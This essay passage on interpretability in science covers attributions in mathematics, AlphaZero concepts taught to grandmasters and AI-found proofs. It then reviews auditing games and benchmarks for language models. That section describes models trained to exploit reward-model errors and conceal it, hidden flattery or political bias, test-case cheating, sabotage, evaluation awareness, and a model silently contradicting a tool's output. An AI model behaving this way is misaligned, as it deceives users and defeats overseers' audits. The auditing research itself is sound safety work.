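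Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided the mathematicians' intuition. In his view, they only learned from it which features seemed important, and this helped them narrow many possible conjectures down to a few. His account slightly understates how much help they got, because the attribution also ranked the injectivity radius highly, just below the top three inputs.

He accepts that machine learning contributed much more to the project's other theorem, which concerns symmetries. Mathematicians had conjectured about 40 years earlier that a certain polynomial can be calculated from a certain network of points and arrows. Some of these networks have 362,880 points, too many for people to study by eye. Davies and colleagues trained a model to predict the polynomial, then looked at which parts of each network most affected its predictions. Arrows of one type, called extremal reflections,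 appeared in those parts more often than expected, even though the model had never received the arrows' labels. This led the mathematicians to find a way to split each network into two parts and prove that the polynomial can be calculated from them.

The theorem guarantees only that one suitable split exists. The researchers also conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old conjecture, and they checked their new conjecture on about three million examples.

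Neither project measured uplift, since no comparable group of mathematicians worked on the same problems without the attributions. Projects in which an attribution did not lead to a result are also less likely to appear in a journal, so two successes are not enough to estimate how often the method works.

### When an explanation only has to suggest an idea

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses the knot theorem to argue that scientists can safely use models they don't understand. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how people come up with a claim and how they justify it. Scientists don't need to justify a network that only directs their attention to a promising hypothesis, because they will justify the hypothesis in some other way. Opacity becomes a problem when people treat the output as the finding, as when a doctor acts on a model's diagnosis.

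This explains why a crude attribution was good enough. Bilodeau and colleagues found that attributions are often no better than guessing at showing whether raising an input will raise a model's output. The mathematicians instead used theirs to make a shortlist, tested the shortlist by training another network, and worked out the direction and form of the relationship themselves. A bad shortlist would have wasted a few weeks, whereas a bad explanation in a hospital can lead to the wrong treatment before anyone discovers the error.

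Easy and reliable checking therefore matters more here than a faithful explanation. This is similar to Fok and Weld's maze example, except that a proof can take experts months to find.

### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

Chess offers another fairly good check, because programs play far better than any person and can evaluate a suggested move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero used but people did not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

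AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network's internal activity for a given position is a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues define a concept as another list of numbers, v. They measure how strongly a position involves the concept with the dot product v · z, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results.

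To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a v with few non-zero entries that satisfied

v · z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, move t) for every move t

A concept that meets this condition is present more strongly throughout the preferred line, so it may be the reason for AlphaZero's choice. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

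Many lists of numbers can meet such a condition by accident. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, preprint) reports a test of the method on themes that chess players already have names for. When the researchers pushed the network's internal activity in the direction of such a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The concepts the method finds can therefore affect the network's moves, as a faithful explanation requires.

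The researchers then filtered the concepts in three ways:

- **Difficulty.** They searched only positions on which a late version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one disagreed, since these were likely to involve ideas that it had learned late in training.
- **Teachability.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept had to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
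- **Novelty.** They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games into the network. They kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed the last two filters. The novelty test is a reasonable screen, but it compares a concept with games people have played, and a player may know an idea without having had a chance to use it.

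### The grandmasters' scores

The four participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world championship titles. Each received three or four concepts. For each concept, they first tried to find the best move in about four positions, then saw AlphaZero's move and calculations for those positions, and finally tried about four new ones. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

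| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The lessons contained no verbal explanation, and nobody told the grandmasters which positions belonged together. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by the opponent, then retreated it to the same square. This pawn move weakened the opposing king so much that AlphaZero could later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better game. The grandmaster found none of the four moves for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

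Other lessons failed, including one on gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early position but rejected the correct pawn advance in a later one because it seemed to let the opponent keep the extra material. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but this seems too small. Scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is less certain than they suggest.

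A more important weakness is the lack of a control group. The grandmasters may have improved because the first positions taught them to expect strange moves, not because they had learned specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less susceptible to it. They had ruled out a similar explanation for the early AlphaZero's improvement by training it on random positions, and could have given some grandmasters random positions too. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

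Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It shows that people can get better at predicting a stronger player's moves by studying a few well-chosen examples, but it did not test whether they won more games. No one managed to state the concepts clearly in words, and the researchers warn that their own descriptions may be incomplete.

### Models of proteins and cells

Biologists hope to learn in a similar way from large networks trained on protein sequences or on gene activity in single cells. They can study these networks with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal activity. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) describes the results so far as mixed. Studies of protein models have recovered known biological concepts, but studies of single-cell models have been less encouraging. The underlying difficulty is that these methods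 interpret "the *model*, not the *world*". A network can predict well by using patterns unrelated to the mechanism that produced the data, as the pneumonia models did with asthma.

*Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes one of the more promising results, an internal structure in the single-cell model scGPT that follows the development of blood cells. The paper extracts this structure as a separate, compact algorithm that was competitive with existing methods. This shows that the model contains usable information about blood cells, but finding out whether it also contains a biological fact that nobody knew requires experiments on cells.

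*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that scientists treat any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world, derive predictions from it, and test them with new data or experiments, if possible without using the model. The knot project divided the work in the same way, but laboratory tests are slower than computer experiments on knots and less conclusive than a proof.

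### Proofs that people read afterwards

In the knot project, a network suggested a pattern and people proved the theorem. By late 2026, AI systems were finding proofs too. On 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the famous Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Some of the proofs came with certificates from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

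His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career, but she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to assemble one of the key claims from statements scattered across the text. She needed an explanation of the proof, and a faithful account of the internal activity of the model that found it would probably not have helped her understand why the theorem is true.

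The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture shows how understanding can follow. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed the conjecture in the late 2000s. It concerns whether a quantum computer can answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits while reading exponentially fewer bits than an ordinary computer. If a quantum computer reads the string T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

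PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) illustrates influence with a polynomial in four bits:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

A bit's influence is the change in f when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₃ always changes f by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, and vice versa, so each has an influence of 0.02. An ordinary computer estimating f should therefore read x₄ first. If x₄ is 1, f is between 0.6 and 0.9, and if it is 0, f is between 0.1 and 0.4.

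An ordinary computer can repeat this, always reading the most influential bit left, until the value hardly depends on the remaining bits. If an influential bit always exists, the ordinary computer needs only moderately more readings than the quantum computer. The new theorem guarantees such a bit, with an influence of at least about 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof with its own research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers at Stanford and MIT, who had proved a special case in August, then studied the proof and wrote a shorter account for other experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he did not yet understand the proof himself. He believed it because of the Lean certificate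 and because these experts had understood it.

Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they meant. The experts' account shows other mathematicians which ideas made the proof work, so they can use them elsewhere. It can also help prevent mistakes about what a theorem implies. After PSI's announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. Aaronson replied that it rules out only one type of quantum advantage, which he and Ambainis had already expected not to exist. The result doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for example, because that algorithm depends on a repeating pattern that random strings lack.

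Some proofs will be much harder to understand. Later in November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read a line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to finish it.

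Attributions like the one used for knots will probably matter less in mathematics now that AI systems can find both conjectures and proofs. Mathematicians still have to decide which problems are worth solving and work out what the solutions mean. Moshkovitz imagines a "heavenly" future for people with creative ideas, which AI could check and develop. She still suspects that the Unique Games Conjecture has a more natural proof than the one OpenAI released.

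## Language models with hidden behaviours: do tools that read a model's internals help auditors?

Auditors can rarely test a theory about why a language model behaves oddly as conclusively as a mathematician can test an idea from a neural network with a proof, so it is hard to know how often the auditors' tools lead them to the right answer. Researchers can measure this in an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and auditors investigate the model without knowing what the behaviour is. As with planted faults in image classifiers, the researchers know the answer, so they can measure how much a tool helps by giving it to only some of the auditors.

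AI companies audit new models before release for tendencies such as deceiving users or cheating on tests. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools read or change its weights or internal activity, which might reveal information that never appears in the model's outputs.

### Four human teams

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early auditing game that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with human teams. Companies train chatbots partly by having a second model, called a reward model, score the chatbot's answers as a person might. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models could make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited mistakes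 it had not practised on, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores. It had learned not to disclose this aim.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a while, each received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded. The key step was finding the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and adds that a real fault may not have a small set of documents that explains it.

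The best team found the documents after one researcher had worked for 90 minutes with a white-box tool called a sparse autoencoder.

### Sparse autoencoders and descriptions in words

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, h. Single numbers in the list rarely correspond to anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder approximates the whole list as a sum:

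h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern that the autoencoder has learned from many examples, and each a is the strength of that pattern. Training keeps almost all the strengths at zero for any one token, so only a few patterns remain to interpret. Researchers call these patterns features, but they are inside the model, unlike input features such as income. A person or another model labels a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

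The output is a list of labelled features. When Anthropic's model wrote a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the active features concerned cooking, recipes and, more suspiciously, mistakes made by reward models.

The best team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One feature responded most strongly to the documents about reward models. Anthropic's researchers found the relevant documents just as easily by entering the same sentence into a search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, so the features may not have revealed knowledge that the model was hiding.

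The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from one odd answer, a recipe to which the model had added chocolate. A search for similar training documents found only other recipes, whereas the active features pointed to reward models. The researchers also switched those features on and off and found that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

Newer tools describe internal activity in sentences. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activity, such as which language a text is in. A natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model. The first turns the activity h into a short text, and the second tries to reconstruct h from that text alone.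 Training adjusts both copies to make this as small as possible:

L = average of ‖ h − h(rebuilt) ‖²

The reconstruction gets worse when a text leaves out something important. After training, the texts preserved enough information to reconstruct 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity. However, the training does not directly reward true statements.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description of the model's activity at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". To check that the description was faithful, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in it, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activity. They pushed the model's activity in the direction of the difference, and the rhyme changed accordingly about half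 the time.

But the descriptions of the couplet also quoted earlier lines that did not exist, and the description of a text about Korean historical records cited a source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were true more often than specific details, and that statements were also more often true when they recurred over several tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

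### Agents as auditors

People cannot play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, so in July 2025 Anthropic gave it to an AI agent, which researchers can restart as often as they like. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

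Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce at least one success 43% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the improvement. The researchers had also used the same game to develop the agent, which may have inflated its results.

Anthropic reported that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents succeeded only with a sparse autoencoder whose training data included the made-up documents, and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as another way to search the data.

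Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with tools trained only on general text. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can give an auditor something that data search cannot. The natural language autoencoder helped agents connect the individual odd behaviours to reward models, but it did not help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

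The researchers applied the tool to a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward models' mistakes, an advantage that an auditor would lack. When they applied it to a later layer, the descriptions never mentioned reward models.

### AuditBench

Results from one model with one hidden aim cannot show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Four models have each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to disclose the behaviour.

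An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could chat with the model in every run. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

Three of the black-box tools take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering a user. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor fixes the first words of the model's answer. The agent either used these tools by itself or had a helper model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

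| Tools added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with helper | 51.6% |
| User sampling with helper | 53.2% |
| Text completion with helper | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

In a March blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues put the success rate at about 37% with chat alone and already above 50% with the best tools.

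The effect of white-box tools depended on how the team had trained the model. Averaged over the five white-box tools, the change from chat alone was:

| The model learned its behaviour from | Weaker training against disclosure | Stronger training against disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

White-box tools helped only on the easiest models, where they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the same models, text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On the hardest models, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it.

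Some gains were much larger than the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active features concerned AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But two black-box tools with a helper did slightly better, at 15 of 16.

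### Why accurate tools often failed to help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking a judge model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results, for three reasons.

Agents underuse good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. The agent found behaviours in only about 15% of runs, although the version with a helper revealed those behaviours reliably. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

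Noisy tools give agents false leads. A model steered towards honesty often admits to misconduct it does not engage in, and the agent then wastes time investigating it. Another tool gave agents summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and missed behaviours that a few ordinary questions would have revealed.

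Agents also fail to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed active features about input and output formats in programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. Similarly, many clinicians in the Michigan study accepted a diagnosis of pneumonia even when the heat map highlighted the patient's bones.

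A more capable agent might overcome all three problems, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the study began. But even with better agents, AuditBench would not show how often a tool leads an auditor to report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, because all 56 of its models have one and wrong guesses are not penalised. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit procedure on a mix of harmless models and models that the team had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the test covered only five models, and the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing.

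### CHIVE and behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested white-box tools on odd behaviours that arose without anyone planting them. Their system, CHIVE, finds such behaviours and investigates them by experiment:

1. It runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 answers to each.
2. An investigator model reads the answers, flags a surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
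3. The investigator edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time, and measures how much the behaviour's frequency changes.
4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One investigation concerned Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor( random() × max ) + min

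Here random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), rounding the product down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated this range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9.

The investigator suspected that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model, since they suggest the upper and lower limits of the result. It replaced them with "a" and "b" and changed nothing else. The error then appeared in 1 answer out of 30, a fall of 83 percentage points. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Anyone who can run the model can check this counterfactual explanation.

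To test the white-box tools, Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, counted it as false if the change was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. Dropping these cases makes mislabelling less likely, since each frequency is estimated from only 30 answers. If the true frequency is 50% both before and after an edit, the measured difference has a standard error of about 13 points, so chance could easily produce a change of 15 points but hardly ever one of 50.

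A predictor model then read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also use a white-box tool up to five times. The scores below are AUCs for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUC here is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
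|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and for different numbers of tool calls. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not help. Weak agents therefore probably do not explain this failure, though they may have contributed to the one in AuditBench.

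### What the tools' output left out

The predictor did use the tools. For the function above, the natural language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor recognise that the names were the cause. In another case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a program that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma was distinguishing programs that generate text from those that don't, and the predictor correctly concluded that adding a reminder about natural-language replies to the prompt would make no difference.

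Other descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked Gemma about the goals people set on the streaming site Twitch. The user didn't name a channel, but Gemma looked up one called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the right answer.

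The underlying problem is that the tools almost never connect a cause in the prompt with a behaviour, as each claim in this test does. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, which the predictor already had from the conversation, but explicitly connected them in only three cases. Weaker clues were more common, but adding them to the predictions improved the AUC by only 0.001.

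The missing connection also biased the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on claims where the edit had no effect, and fell from 73% to 63% on claims where it had one.

CHIVE's experiments were more useful as training data. Karvonen and colleagues used them to train two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and both became about as good at it as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. In a further experiment with two small models trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, which suggests that the models had not learned to inspect their own workings.

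### The case for using the tools before release

Anthropic uses these tools in its audits of new models and reports some of the findings in system cards, the documents that companies publish about a model's abilities and risks. Three of CHIVE's four developers work at Anthropic. In a blog post about the project, they give several reasons for continuing to use the tools despite the result.

Tools that read a model's internals may work better in audits before release than they did on CHIVE, where most behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. Audits before release concern more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer internal representations. The developers offer no evidence for this, and they concede that failure on simple behaviours is not an encouraging sign for harder ones.

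The developers also point out that auditors often want to know what a model represented internally, not what would have happened with a different prompt. For example, an auditor may report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. But the developers acknowledge that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it not viewed doing so as legitimate. That is a causal claim, and CHIVE's results suggest that these tools support such claims poorly.

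A common argument for the tools is that they suggest hypotheses, which auditors can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this argument on four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model had the right cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and in two cases both models did so in every attempt. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor should probably ask a language model for guesses before using a tool that reads the audited model's internals.

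The strongest argument for these tools is that they give evidence about a model's internal states that no other method can obtain. An important example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass an audit and still be dangerous.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their tool detects evaluation awareness that the model does not mention. On ordinary coding conversations, the tool indicated awareness in 4% of cases. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The readings fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But someone reading the prompts could also have noticed that some looked like tests, so these two results don't show that the tool detects anything beyond what is visible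 in the prompts. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers kept the prompts the same and changed the model's internal activity to increase or decrease awareness. The readings changed as expected, although the researchers had calculated the change to apply from prompts that mentioned testing.

### Two audits by Anthropic

Anthropic tried several interpretability methods in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In one case, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The auditors wanted to know whether it had meant to deceive the user.

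| What the conversation showed | What only the internal readings showed |
|---|---|
| The tool returned 492 and the model reported 491 | The model had already worked out 491 before the tool ran |
| The model did not mention the conflict | References to deception appeared only as it wrote the answer, not earlier |

The researchers concluded from the readings that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A second method, which traces how internal features contribute to an answer, supported the first part of this conclusion. It indicated that the model had relied more on its own earlier result than on the tool's.

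Much of this could be learned without the readings. In the guessing test, the first guess of both older Claude models, in all ten attempts, was the correct cause, that the model had trusted its own calculation. The readings added the timing of the references to deception, and the judgement about intent depends on that timing. But the absence of earlier references is weak evidence, because the tool can miss things. In another test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but the tool's descriptions of neighbouring words did not mention the suspicion.

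Anthropic now applies readings of a model's internals to whole sets of audit conversations. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 rates each conversation from 1 to 10 for several internal states. An investigator model examines the conversation with interpretability tools, and a judge gives the score. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness means the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

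The rise is a good reason for more caution about Mythos 5.2's test results. The 43% is harder to interpret because the investigator saw the conversations as well as the readings, so we can't tell how many cases someone reading only the conversations would have found. The figure also depends on connecting an internal state to a choice, and the tools in CHIVE's test almost never described such connections. As cheema complains, the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic could estimate this by making the test prompts more realistic and measuring whether the model behaves worse.

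### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

White-box tools helped somewhat in auditing games but not in CHIVE's test. Karvonen and colleagues think the results differ because the behaviours arose in different ways. Training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces that appear even in unrelated conversations. In one earlier study, researchers trained a model to keep a word secret, and an auditor could find the word by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the prompt. This method would not have worked on Gemma's coding error, because two names in the prompt caused it.

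AuditBench's results are consistent with this. The tools helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it, and the benefit disappeared when the researchers changed the training method. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults developed gradually.

But some natural faults resemble planted ones. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. Like the secret word, this fault came from a specific part of the training data, and the descriptions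 contained a clue to it that was not in the prompt. Auditing games may therefore be a reasonable guide to faults of this kind, but a poor guide to mistakes caused by something in the prompt.

The two kinds of test also set different tasks. An agent in AuditBench has to discover an unknown behaviour, while the predictor in CHIVE's test already knows the behaviour and has to judge one possible cause. A tool could help discover behaviours but not judge their causes, even on the same model. Researchers could check whether the models or the tasks explain the different results by running CHIVE's prompt edits on AuditBench's models and seeing whether the tools help there.
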